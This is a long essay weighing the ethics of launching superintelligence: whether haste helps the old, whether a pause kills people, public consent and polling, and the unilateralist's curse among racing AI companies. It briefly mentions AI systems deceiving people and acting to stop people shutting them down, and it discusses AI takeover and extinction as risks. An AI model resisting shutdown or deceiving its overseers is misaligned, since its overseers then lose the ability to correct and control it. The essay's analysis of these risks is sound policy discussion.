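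Whether the old are worse off depends on how one counts. Someone aged 78 with 8 years left is badly off if only the remaining years matter, but has already had far more life than a teenager. Bostrom rejects counting the years people have already had, and finds it more plausible to count the total length of a life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, with only one dose available. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should get it just for having lived less so far. But if total length is what matters, the 78-year-old has no special claim over a 16-year-old with 70 years left, since both will live to 86. The argument works better for a teenager with a fatal illness, who is badly off however one counts.

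Bostrom also judges how badly off people are by what would happen to them without superintelligence. But a failed launch would kill all children, including those who would not otherwise have died young, and their lives would be the shortest of anyone's. Someone who cares most about whoever ends up worst off, as Teresa does, therefore has a reason to give children's objections extra weight.

The "full cup" view, that about seventy years of life is enough, sharpens the conflict. The 78-year-old would gain little from extra years and lose little by dying, though a better quality of life would still be worth having. A ten-year-old could lose most of a full life. If she already has an 85% chance of reaching seventy (a made-up figure), then even a launch that would guarantee she got there if it succeeded would improve her chance only if the risk was below 15%. Even if Bostrom is right to reject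 the view, someone who has had seventy good years can want more without having as strong a claim to them as someone who has had ten.

The poor may also not get the treatments. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country and people who work on a successful launch might benefit more than others, but he leaves this out of his analysis. If someone with 40 years left has only an even chance of getting the extra 20 years, their break-even risk falls from 33% to 20%. A developer who argues for haste on behalf of the world's poor should be able to explain how the treatments will reach them.

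### Does a pause kill people?

People who defend taking the risk can reply that a government that imposes a pause is also deciding who lives, without asking the people who will die. If a superintelligence would have cured someone's cancer in 2028 and a government delays it until 2038, that person dies because of the delay.

The size of a risk matters in nearly every moral theory, but the theories differ on what can justify imposing it. A person can think driving is reasonable and drunk driving isn't, because of how likely each is to kill someone, without thinking that enough happy drunk drivers would make up for a dead pedestrian. Decker thinks people who object on principle to imposing risks are hypocrites, since they drive to work and give one another the flu. He is wrong to say that they have accepted consequentialism once they start arguing about which risks are too high.

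The usual reply to this accusation is that killing is worse than letting die. A company that launches a superintelligence that kills a healthy woman has caused her death, whereas a man who dies of cancer during a pause was killed by the cancer. The difference is real, but a government that bans something does more than stand by. Someone who holds back a lifeguard about to rescue a drowning swimmer has done something close to killing the swimmer.

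Still, suppose the lifeguard wants to reach her by driving a speedboat through a crowd of bathers. It would be right to stop him if he was likely to kill some of them, even if the swimmer then drowned. She has a claim to be rescued, but not by endangering everyone else. It would be wrong to stop him if the danger to the bathers was one in a billion. It would also be wrong to forbid him to swim out to her. A pause is similarly defensible when the danger is serious and the government allows safer kinds of rescue, such as using existing AI for medical research, though patients have a stronger complaint against it when the danger is lower.

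Knutsson suggests that the purpose of imposing a risk matters as well. He thinks a driver may slightly endanger pedestrians to get a badly injured person to hospital for treatment that would prevent a lifetime of pain, but not merely to increase someone's pleasure. If so, curing disease can justify more risk than making people richer. Bostrom might add, correctly, that nearly everyone put at risk will also need such cures, though most of them won't need them for decades.

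Withholding a benefit also differs from inflicting a loss. A woman killed at 30 loses years she would otherwise have had, while a man who dies at 86 misses years that nobody yet knows how to give him. If taking away a year is twice as bad as failing to provide one, then in the launch with a 30% risk, the younger person's loss of 7 years counts as 14 and outweighs the older person's gain of 11.6. The factor of two is arbitrary, but even a modest difference can reverse the result.

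The distinction between taking a benefit away and failing to create it weakens once the benefit exists. Locking up a finished medicine is more like taking it from the patient than like failing to invent it. This is a problem for Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and pause before deploying it. A late pause may be the most useful for safety, but it's also the hardest to explain to someone who is dying, because the machine that might save them is already built. However, the machine would still be untested, and doctors are allowed to refuse to give out an untested drug, particularly one that could kill people other than the patient.

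Both distinctions are less clear for governments than for companies. A government that permits a launch only allows a company to endanger people, and a government that forbids one only allows diseases to take their course. It can't defend either choice simply by saying that it did nothing, because it makes the rules the company follows. So it has to compare how each policy affects people and decide which complaints are stronger.

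Suppose a ten-year pause would reduce the risk of extinction from 30% to 10%, and that success at either date would add 20 years to the life of anyone still alive. A person with 70 years left could expect 82 more years with the pause and 63 without it, a gain of 19. A person with 8 years left would die during the pause and lose the 11.6 extra years they could have expected without it. The younger person has the stronger claim, but the pause would still be very bad for the older one. A government that imposed it would owe such people a serious effort to get them treatments by other means, and it shouldn't tell them that waiting does them no harm.

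### Profit and shared danger

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", Fortune reported. Both companies were planning to sell shares to the public, and a separate Fortune (2026) article noted that they would have to disclose their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. Investors who read such a warning can decline to buy the shares, but they would still be exposed to the existential risk.

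Knutsson thinks it is worse to impose a risk when the person deciding gets the benefit and someone else bears the danger, as when one person risks another's life to make a fortune. AI executives are in a slightly different position, since a misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone would kill them too. Sharing the danger makes it more believable that they think the odds are good, but it doesn't give them permission to impose the risk, just as it doesn't for the taxi driver, who would also be in the car, or for a drunk driver, who may die in the crash.

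Facing the same danger doesn't give people the same interests either, if they would benefit unequally. Suppose two people each have 40 years left and would gain 20 more from a successful launch. One also expects success to bring enough wealth and fame to make every later year twice as good. On the same simple calculation, that person breaks even at a 67% risk of extinction, and the other at 33%. At any risk between those figures, the launch is a good bet only for the person who expects to become rich and famous.

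There is good evidence that company leaders are sincere when they warn about extinction, and it would be unfair to conclude that they do it to make money. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that many of them gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. This is weaker evidence about whether money affects how the leaders respond to their own warnings.

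Many of those leaders believe they can build superintelligence more safely than their rivals. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) asks whether this makes it moral to endanger everyone, and whether being paid billions changes the answer. He isn't sure, but he thinks anyone who takes on the job has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

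The appeal to safety works only if the safer company replaces the more dangerous one. Suppose a rival's launch would carry a 20% risk of extinction and the safer company's would carry 10%. If the safer company's launch prevents the rival's, the risk halves. If both go ahead and the risks are independent, the total is 28%, so the safer company's launch has increased the risk. Häggström accepts that beliefs like this help to explain the race, along with commercial pressure and confidence in solving alignment, but he says they don't automatically excuse it. He compares a company that goes ahead because others will to someone who always cheats in a game where everyone would do better by cooperating.

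### Gambling for the greater good

Some people might endanger everyone for unselfish reasons. In his September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks calls utilitarians at AI companies an "insider threat". He imagines the public voting to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge. A utilitarian who thought that decision would waste an enormous amount of future happiness might release an AI capable of taking over, accepting some risk of extinction. Hendrycks wants the government to eventually block such people from influencing AI development.

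His example points to a real danger in adding up everyone's welfare. If a large enough total can justify anything, it can justify overriding other people's refusal. But the essay doesn't show that anyone at an AI company plans to do this. One of its main examples is Tom Davidson, a researcher who wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover". As Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruling the world, not with democracy.

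One reader discussing the essay in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* noted that effective altruists, many of whom lean towards utilitarianism, worry almost obsessively about human extinction. A utilitarian might want people to survive and stay in control because AIs may turn out to feel nothing, or to suffer. Another reader pointed out that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue its own arbitrary goals, not anyone's happiness, though a third thought it might still look after its own wellbeing very effectively. A reader also argued that unwelcome conclusions are no reason to reject impartiality, since slave owners would have found impartial concern for welfare unwelcome too.

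Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, which weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. By one reader's account, the paper on Eigenism gives the family dog about 75% as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined. Since most people are strangers from different cultures to any one decision-maker, that would be an alarming principle for deciding whether to endanger everyone.

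The essay also criticizes the wrong argument for haste. Total utilitarians usually have strong reasons to wait, because they count future generations. Bostrom's and Decker's cases for launching soon both leave those generations out. A government that removed every utilitarian from the AI companies would still face people who want to hurry for the sake of their sick parents.

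## Has humanity consented, and could it?

Nobody has asked everyone on Earth whether they accept the risk of superintelligence, and it's unclear how anybody could. If a taxi driver asks the passengers whether to jump an opening drawbridge and they all say yes, they can hardly complain that the driver put them at risk, even if the jump was a stupid idea. The same might be true of superintelligence if everyone understood the danger and agreed to it.

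### What doctors have to ask

The rules about consent are strictest in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts how, during the twentieth century, informed consent replaced the expectation that patients trust that the "doctor knows best". The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on people, made voluntary consent "absolutely essential" in medical research.

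A patient's consent to an operation is valid only if she has been told what it involves, how it might go wrong and what the alternatives are. She has to understand this, which rules out small children and delirious people. She also has to be free to refuse, without threats or trickery.

Estimates of the probability that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe range from almost nothing to 40% or more, so nobody could honestly give people a single figure when asking for their consent. This doesn't rule out consent, since patients can agree to try an experimental drug as long as their doctors admit that the risks are unknown. The lack of freedom to refuse is a bigger obstacle. Unlike a patient who turns down an operation, someone who turns down superintelligence is still exposed to it if other people go ahead.

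Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent doesn't work for engineering projects that affect large groups. If every person has a veto, one refusal stops the project. Even if only one person in a million said no to superintelligence, there would be 8,000 refusals. Häggström adds that universal vetoes would halt the technological progress that has made people so much richer. But without a veto, a project can endanger people who have refused it. Hansson thinks it is inappropriate to call this informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

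He also objects that informed consent only lets people accept or reject someone else's finished proposal, when they should help develop the alternatives. A vote on whether to launch a superintelligence in 2028, for example, would leave out the options of launching it later or using weaker AI for medical research instead.

The closest comparable case that has been studied in detail is geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change. One method would put sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, and nobody could opt out of the results. Under the Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines, researchers should ideally get the prior informed consent of the people their work affects. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong thinks this is practically impossible, since it would mean asking nearly everyone alive, as well as people who don't exist yet.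 He also finds serious problems with two weaker kinds of consent, implied and hypothetical.

Wong also raises the question of when to ask for consent. Some researchers fear that geoengineering research leads to deployment because the institutions that do it gather momentum. If AI development works the same way, asking the public just before a launch would be too late. Bostrom's plan to reach AGI quickly and then pause has this problem, because AGI would already exist by the time anyone asked.

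### Does using AI count as agreeing to it?

Implied consent is agreement inferred from what people do in similar situations. An AI company might argue that its customers have shown they accept the risks of AI, much as drivers accept the risks of the road.

Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet has accepted the risk of a wrong formula, but not necessarily a risk of extinction. Wong points out that inferring consent to one from consent to the other assumes that the two risks are comparable, and that people's values as shoppers also apply outside the market. It would also let experts decide for everyone else, since they would judge which risks were similar enough. Customers may not even think they are taking a serious risk. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as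 commercial aviation.

Using AI could count as consent to its risk only if not using it were a way to refuse that risk. The philosopher David Hume made a similar point about the claim that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who could leave only by jumping into the sea. People who avoid AI have no way out at all, because a misaligned superintelligence would endanger them as much as the heaviest users. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, 44% had used AI tools minimally or not at all.

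### Would people agree if they thought about it properly?

Doctors may treat an unconscious patient if she would probably have agreed. Hypothetical consent extends this idea to whole societies and depends on what people would accept if they were, for example, rational and well informed. Like ex ante contractualism, it doesn't involve asking anyone, so it can cover children, citizens of autocracies and people who aren't born yet, but it gives none of them an actual say.

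Whether an imaginary person would consent depends heavily on what they want. On Bostrom's assumptions with a 3% discount rate, someone who cared only about their own life would agree to a launch with up to a 44% risk of extinction. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would refuse any risk above 10% if humanity had a 90% chance of surviving without superintelligence. Both could be rational. Wong doubts that people with incompatible but reasonable ideas of a good life could agree on the conditions for hypothetical consent. He adds that if a decision is legitimate because it serves certain values, its supporters can appeal directly to those values, which may make hypothetical consent redundant.

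An actual refusal should also count for more than hypothetical consent, as it does in surgery. Hypothetical consent is most useful when nobody can ask the person, but most adults can be asked about superintelligence.

Future people are a harder case. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) thinks the debate about whether future generations would consent to inherited genetic changes is so confused that informed consent gives no reason to restrict them. Similarly, future people can't agree to the launch of a superintelligence, but they also can't agree to a pause or to being born. The value of their lives is a better argument for protecting them than their lack of consent.

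### Votes and governments

Democracies often expose people to risks they voted against. A government can approve a nuclear power station without every neighbour's permission, and most people think its decision can be legitimate if the procedure was fair. This is collective consent, which binds members of a group even if they disagree. Wong discusses a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer to rely on political legitimacy instead of informed consent for geoengineering. Under this proposal, decisions would be legitimate if made by legitimate political institutions that represented everyone affected and respected their moral rights.

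No institution represents everyone whom superintelligence would affect. Sanders's proposal for federal approval of advanced AI would give American voters some control through their government, but Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population. China's government could also agree to a launch, but Chinese citizens couldn't vote their leaders out if they objected. Most other countries have no leading AI company, so they have little to license or forbid.

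Those countries might also get fewer of the benefits. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by someone who signed a statement against superintelligence, warns that without a global consensus "the risks will be shared by all, but the upside won't". Plans to slow down can also leave these countries out of the decision. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree to limit new data centres and then invite other countries to join. Those countries might be allowed more data centres to serve their own people, which would benefit them, but they would have no say in whether to slow down.

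Even an American majority could consent only if it knew what it was voting for, and people who choose a president because of inflation haven't authorised anyone to build a superintelligence. Häggström wrote in 2025 that democratic consent would require well-informed voters and election campaigns centred on AI risk, and that neither existed.

### A majority of the world

In 2026, Häggström proposed a more demanding standard. He considers it reasonable to ask for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" before taking the most momentous action in human history. Asking everyone to agree, he thinks, would amount to a prohibition, which "even I might say is a bit much". He says Bostrom's silence about consent suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset".

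Häggström's charge is harsh for a paper about whether a launch would benefit people. A medical study can show that an operation prolongs life without discussing who should consent to it, and Bostrom says that his models don't by themselves support any policy. The charge applies more strongly to anyone who uses those models as a reason to launch.

His standard is also harder to meet than it sounds. Roughly 30% of people are under 18. If they can't give valid consent, about 71% of adults would have to say yes to make up a bare majority of the world's population. A vote at the United Nations wouldn't show that a majority had consented, because India and Tuvalu would each have one vote. A worldwide referendum would include countries where people can't safely criticise their government, or where hardly anyone has heard the arguments.

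Even a referendum that approved launching a superintelligence wouldn't be informed consent in the medical sense, because patients consent individually. It would be collective consent, so its supporters would have to explain why those who voted against it should accept the result. People who lose an ordinary election can hope to win the next one, but a failed launch would leave no later election to win.

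Another option that seems fair is to give people more say the more they have at stake. If the stake is measured in remaining years of life, a ten-year-old would get far more votes than a 78-year-old, and an adult would have to cast them. If the stake is simply a person's life, everyone has the same stake, and the proposal reduces to either equal votes or a veto for each person.

### What people say when someone asks

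The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

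The statement requires public buy-in as well as scientific consensus, so it addresses who may take the gamble as well as whether it is safe enough. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, described the statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That description leaves out the need for public buy-in, without which even a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would still be forbidden. The statement doesn't specify how strong the buy-in must be, or whether "public" means Americans or everyone.

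The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, released the Bryson Gillette survey with it. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" that would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. Afterwards, 64% opposed developing it under current conditions, but most respondents did not want a permanent ban. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it once someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe.

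Campaigners have stretched the results. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure seems to count everyone except the 5% who supported fast, unregulated development (Future of Life Institute, 2025). But 16% of respondents wanted companies to develop superhuman AI either as quickly as possible or through normal business processes, and others were undecided. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that AI developers hadn't asked humanity for permission and added, "We did", but the institute had asked only 2,000 Americans. SafeAI's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) states in its summary that "most" people think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, but its own figure is 46%.

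Wording matters at least as much. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. In some questions, they had to choose between two policies, one of which was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. That ban amounts to a pause. The table compares the results with those of the 2025 survey.

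| Survey | Choice or proposal | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or compulsory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| AI Policy Institute | Companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Bryson Gillette | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two thirds support |
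| Bryson Gillette | Slow, heavily regulated development | Nearly three quarters support |

Support for the temporary ban fell by 42 percentage points when the alternative changed from no regulation to safety standards. This supports Hansson's concern about who develops the alternatives, since whoever chose the options could have reported a large majority either for or against a ban. The 82% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and this one mentioned nothing they would have to give up.

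People can support incompatible policies if a survey asks about them separately. In a Bryson Gillette survey, 52% of respondents who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, and at least as many supported heavy regulation, their most popular option. Some of them must therefore have supported both.

The surveys are more consistent about who should decide. The American adults preferred international scientific organisations and national regulators to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, with technology companies fourth. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review. Many people apparently want someone other than the companies to decide for them, and such an arrangement is closer to collective consent than to giving each person a veto.

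### How much risk would people accept?

When Noetel and his colleagues asked Australians about this more directly in 2025, half the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Their refusal is more striking because "catastrophe" could mean something less than extinction.

Half the respondents turned down this offer, even though it would add about 19 years to the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left (0.99 × 60 − 40), if the 1% is treated as a risk of death. They may care about other people and the future, or doubt that they would get the extra years. Some may dislike risking a catastrophe for any benefit. The result gives some support to Häggström's guess that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk to live to 1,000, although the benefit here was much smaller and up to half the respondents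 might have accepted the offer.

The survey also found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. At the world's current death rate, about 7% of people would die during the delay. If the catastrophe were extinction, a typical person's chance of living to see a successful launch would fall from 95% to about 92%. People who wanted only to live to see superintelligence should therefore slightly prefer no delay. Even delays of 50 years had majority support, although many of the adults who answered would die before one ended.

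These answers don't reveal a single acceptable level of risk. Nearly everyone wanted AI to be at least as safe as a commercial flight, on which a passenger's chance of dying is about 1 in 30 million. Yet when the question mentioned large benefits, perhaps half would tolerate a risk of 1 in 100, which is 300,000 times as high. The gap is far too large to come only from comparing a risk per flight with a single risk of catastrophe.

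Bostrom argues that the old have the most to gain from haste, but they seem less keen on it than his argument suggests. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 73% of American voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. In the Bryson Gillette survey, people who wanted superhuman AI developed under current conditions were also younger than average. The pattern may reverse for extinction. In 2023, YouGov found that 62% of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. Older people may worry more than the young about how AI is changing the world they know, but less about extinction.

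### What can a poll settle?

These polls cover two rich, English-speaking democracies with less than 5% of the world's population. They also record quick answers from people who may know little about the subject. Just under half of the Americans in the Bryson Gillette survey could correctly judge AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer knew that AI systems can act to stop people from shutting them down. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (October 2025) found that only 25% of 3,543 Australians thought AI posed a risk of human extinction within 20 years. If most people don't believe this risk exists, their support for building superintelligence wouldn't be informed consent to the risk.

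More knowledge might increase opposition. Among people who scored highest on Bryson Gillette's quiz about what AI can do, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But people who are already worried may read more about AI, and respondents who described themselves as experts were more open to letting technology companies decide.

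It would be better to give people evidence and time to discuss it before asking them, but they would have to be chosen at random. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, surveyed before the event, gave an average probability of 50.5% that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI researchers had given an average of 16.2% in 2023. Slightly different questions and advances in AI between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are also unlikely to represent everyone else.

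A poll can more easily show that people haven't consented than that they have, because consent requires understanding and refusal doesn't. If a patient refuses an operation she has misunderstood, the surgeon may explain it again but may not operate unless she agrees. AI companies likewise need people to understand the technology and agree, so they can't claim the public's consent by arguing that people who object don't understand it.

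The comparison with a patient has limits, because each person's answer about superintelligence affects everybody else. Suppose 60% of the world, well informed and voting freely, chose to launch at a 10% risk of extinction. They would be risking the lives of the other 3.2 billion people as well as their own. Supporters of majority rule can reply that a veto would let a minority deny everyone else a cure for ageing. But democracies protect some rights from majorities, and the right not to be killed is an obvious candidate. A majority would have a much better case for imposing a tiny risk than a 10% one.

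A majority vote for a pause would also impose a serious loss on the minority, some of whom would die before the launch they wanted. But people who survive a pause can change their minds and vote again. A permanent ban would be harder to justify by a vote, because it would also bind people who objected only to launching before anyone could show that it was safe. In the American survey, those people slightly outnumbered the ones who never wanted superhuman AI.

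## Who may decide when governments and companies disagree?

As long as nobody can give or withhold consent for humanity, anyone able and willing to launch a superintelligence can decide for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this is a problem even when everyone means well. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic one decides, so the step is taken too often. In one of the paper's examples, each of the twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the harms and releases the particles, so the planet cools anyway.

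### Why well-meaning developers launch too often

In their model, N actors each estimate the value of an initiative and go ahead if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate is the true value, V, plus a random error. If V is negative, the chance that a given actor wrongly goes ahead is p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is

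1 − (1 − p)^N

The model assumes that nobody is greedy or biased and that the average estimate is about right. But the actor with the highest estimate decides, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

Suppose five developers have each built an unsafe system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With ten developers it is 65%. To keep the chance of any launch at 10%, each of the five would have to reduce its chance of error to about 2%.

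Real developers use similar methods and tests, so they may all make the same mistake. The table keeps each developer's chance of a mistake at 10% and varies how much of that chance comes from shared flaws. In the middle row, there is a 5% chance that a single flaw causes every developer to make a mistake, and the remaining mistakes are independent.

| Developers' mistakes | At least one wrongly launches | A majority wrongly approves |
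|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.9% |
| Half shared | 28% | 5% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

Shared mistakes weaken the curse, but they also make agreement less reassuring. If five companies call a system safe because they all ran the same flawed test, their agreement is no better evidence than one company's opinion. Pooling evidence is more useful than voting, because a vote ignores how strong each developer's evidence is. If the five companies' errors were independent and followed a bell curve, and they pooled their evidence before judging, they would wrongly approve the system only about 0.2% of the time. But rivals would have to show one another things they normally keep secret.

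Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people acting for the common good should hold back enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They can do this by sharing data and arguments, or by asking what it would mean if they turned out to be the most optimistic of the group. In one version of the model, each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. People can also "comply in action, defy in thought", going along with the group while still thinking it is wrong. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on guidelines, which they did at a conference at Asilomar the following February.

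The result of a vote on whether to launch a superintelligence depends on who can vote. Limiting the vote to companies able to launch one would exclude everyone who stayed out of the field because they thought it was too dangerous, which would tilt the result towards launching. Bostrom and his co-authors note this problem and consider giving a vote to everyone affected, but they leave the question open.

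Bostrom and his co-authors also discuss cases in which conformity seems wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, defends unilateral action more generally. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse can even help when a society is too deferential. Ellsberg's case is a poor guide to decisions that risk extinction, though, because a society can recover from a harmful leak.

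The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one party can block an action. If a good treaty needs five governments to ratify it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, it will fail about 41% of the time, because the government most pessimistic about the treaty can block it for all five.

### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

The model assumes that an initiative is equally good or bad whoever undertakes it. Many AI developers would deny this, because they think a rival's launch would be more dangerous than their own.

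Arms dealers have long made similar excuses. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* mentions an allegation that Prince Charles once defended his appearance at a Dubai arms fair by saying that if Britain didn't sell the weapons, "someone else will", so the sale would make no difference. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines a more ambitious defence of British sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen, that selling the weapons improves the outcome because it lets Britain limit the harm the Saudis do.

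A developer can't defend a decision by claiming both that a rival would do exactly the same thing in its place and that its own involvement makes the world safer, because the first claim rules out the second. If its involvement does affect the race, it may be making the race worse.

"Somebody else would do it anyway" is a poor excuse for doing something seriously wrong. The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a chemist who takes a job in a chemical weapons laboratory because somebody else would otherwise take it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that Glover defended the view that only consequences matter, which makes the excuse a good one if the chemist is right about the facts. But a hired killer isn't innocent just because the client had a second killer waiting. MacAskill (2014), writing about careers, argues more plausibly that every moral theory should treat making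 a difference as one important consideration, which leaves room for others.

Companies can also make this excuse true by acting on it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes this point about companies that might mistreat digital copies of human brains to keep up with competitors. If every company reasons this way, together they create the competition each fears. The same is true of companies racing to superintelligence.

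The claim to improve the outcome is better, but it needs evidence. Let c be the catastrophe probability if the careful company launches and r the probability if its rival does. Let q be the chance that the rival would launch if the careful company held back. If launching first keeps the rival out, and only the risk matters, then launching is better than holding back when

c < q × r

If the careful company's launch carries a 10% risk and the rival's carries 20%, launching first lowers the overall risk only if the rival is more than 50% likely to launch otherwise. If the rival's risk is 12%, that likelihood has to be more than 83%. So the company needs to be right about its rival's intentions as well as about being safer. The physicist Joseph Rotblat misjudged a rival's intentions. Bostrom and colleagues recount that he helped start Britain's atomic bomb project because he feared a German one,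 but later decided he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

Companies are also poor judges of whether they are better than their rivals. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, notes that openly nationalistic plans for winning the race and more high-minded ones rest on the same argument, that AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because the company that most overrates its own caution will feel most entitled to race.

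Buterin was answering Scott Alexander, who opposes telling careful companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do. In Mowshowitz's (2026) summary, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander worries that a global pause probably won't happen and that people will then need the careful companies to be ahead. In a reply quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously.

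### What does a careful developer owe in return?

Amodei began as a biologist and joined the AI field in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. Once he understood the risks, he faced what he describes as "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all." He decided that the overall risk from AI could be lower with a careful company than without one.

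He calls his method a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and its competitors feel pressure to copy them. For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, but being ahead also accelerates the field.

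Amodei's recruiting story is reasonable evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals, but it can't show that Anthropic makes the industry safer overall, because nobody can observe the industry without it. Mowshowitz objects that by racing to superintelligence to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages others to race toward both superintelligence and safety. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can also set a good example from second place. If so, the argument might justify Anthropic's existence but not an effort to stay ahead.

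A developer that builds dangerous systems only because somebody worse would otherwise build them should be ready to stop if the others stop. It should say in advance what evidence would convince it that they had stopped, let outsiders check its own conduct, and support rules that would remove its reason for building. Amodei does fairly well on the last two, with outside evaluators at Anthropic and proposals for binding legislation. But his promise to stop depends on Anthropic ceasing to believe that safe AI is possible, not on what its rivals do. He also calls a pause undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits. Anyone who would keep building even if everyone else verifiably stopped has to justify the risk without appealing to what rivals would do.

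The commitments in Amodei's second essay slow Anthropic down somewhat without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). It will extend the delay if its safety and security work isn't good enough by then. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Amodei has a point when he calls six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

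Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement is much less impressive. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on improving future models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six generations of models separate today's systems from one that nobody can stop, 14-day waits would delay that system by 84 days, and 90-day waits by about a year and a half. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay doing so.

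Amodei could answer that a long wait by Anthropic alone might put a less careful company in the lead. This answer is weaker against a trial pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests that a company stop its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. The company would lose some time but learn whether its rivals are as determined to race as it assumes. Irving acknowledges that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

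### Who should set the pace?

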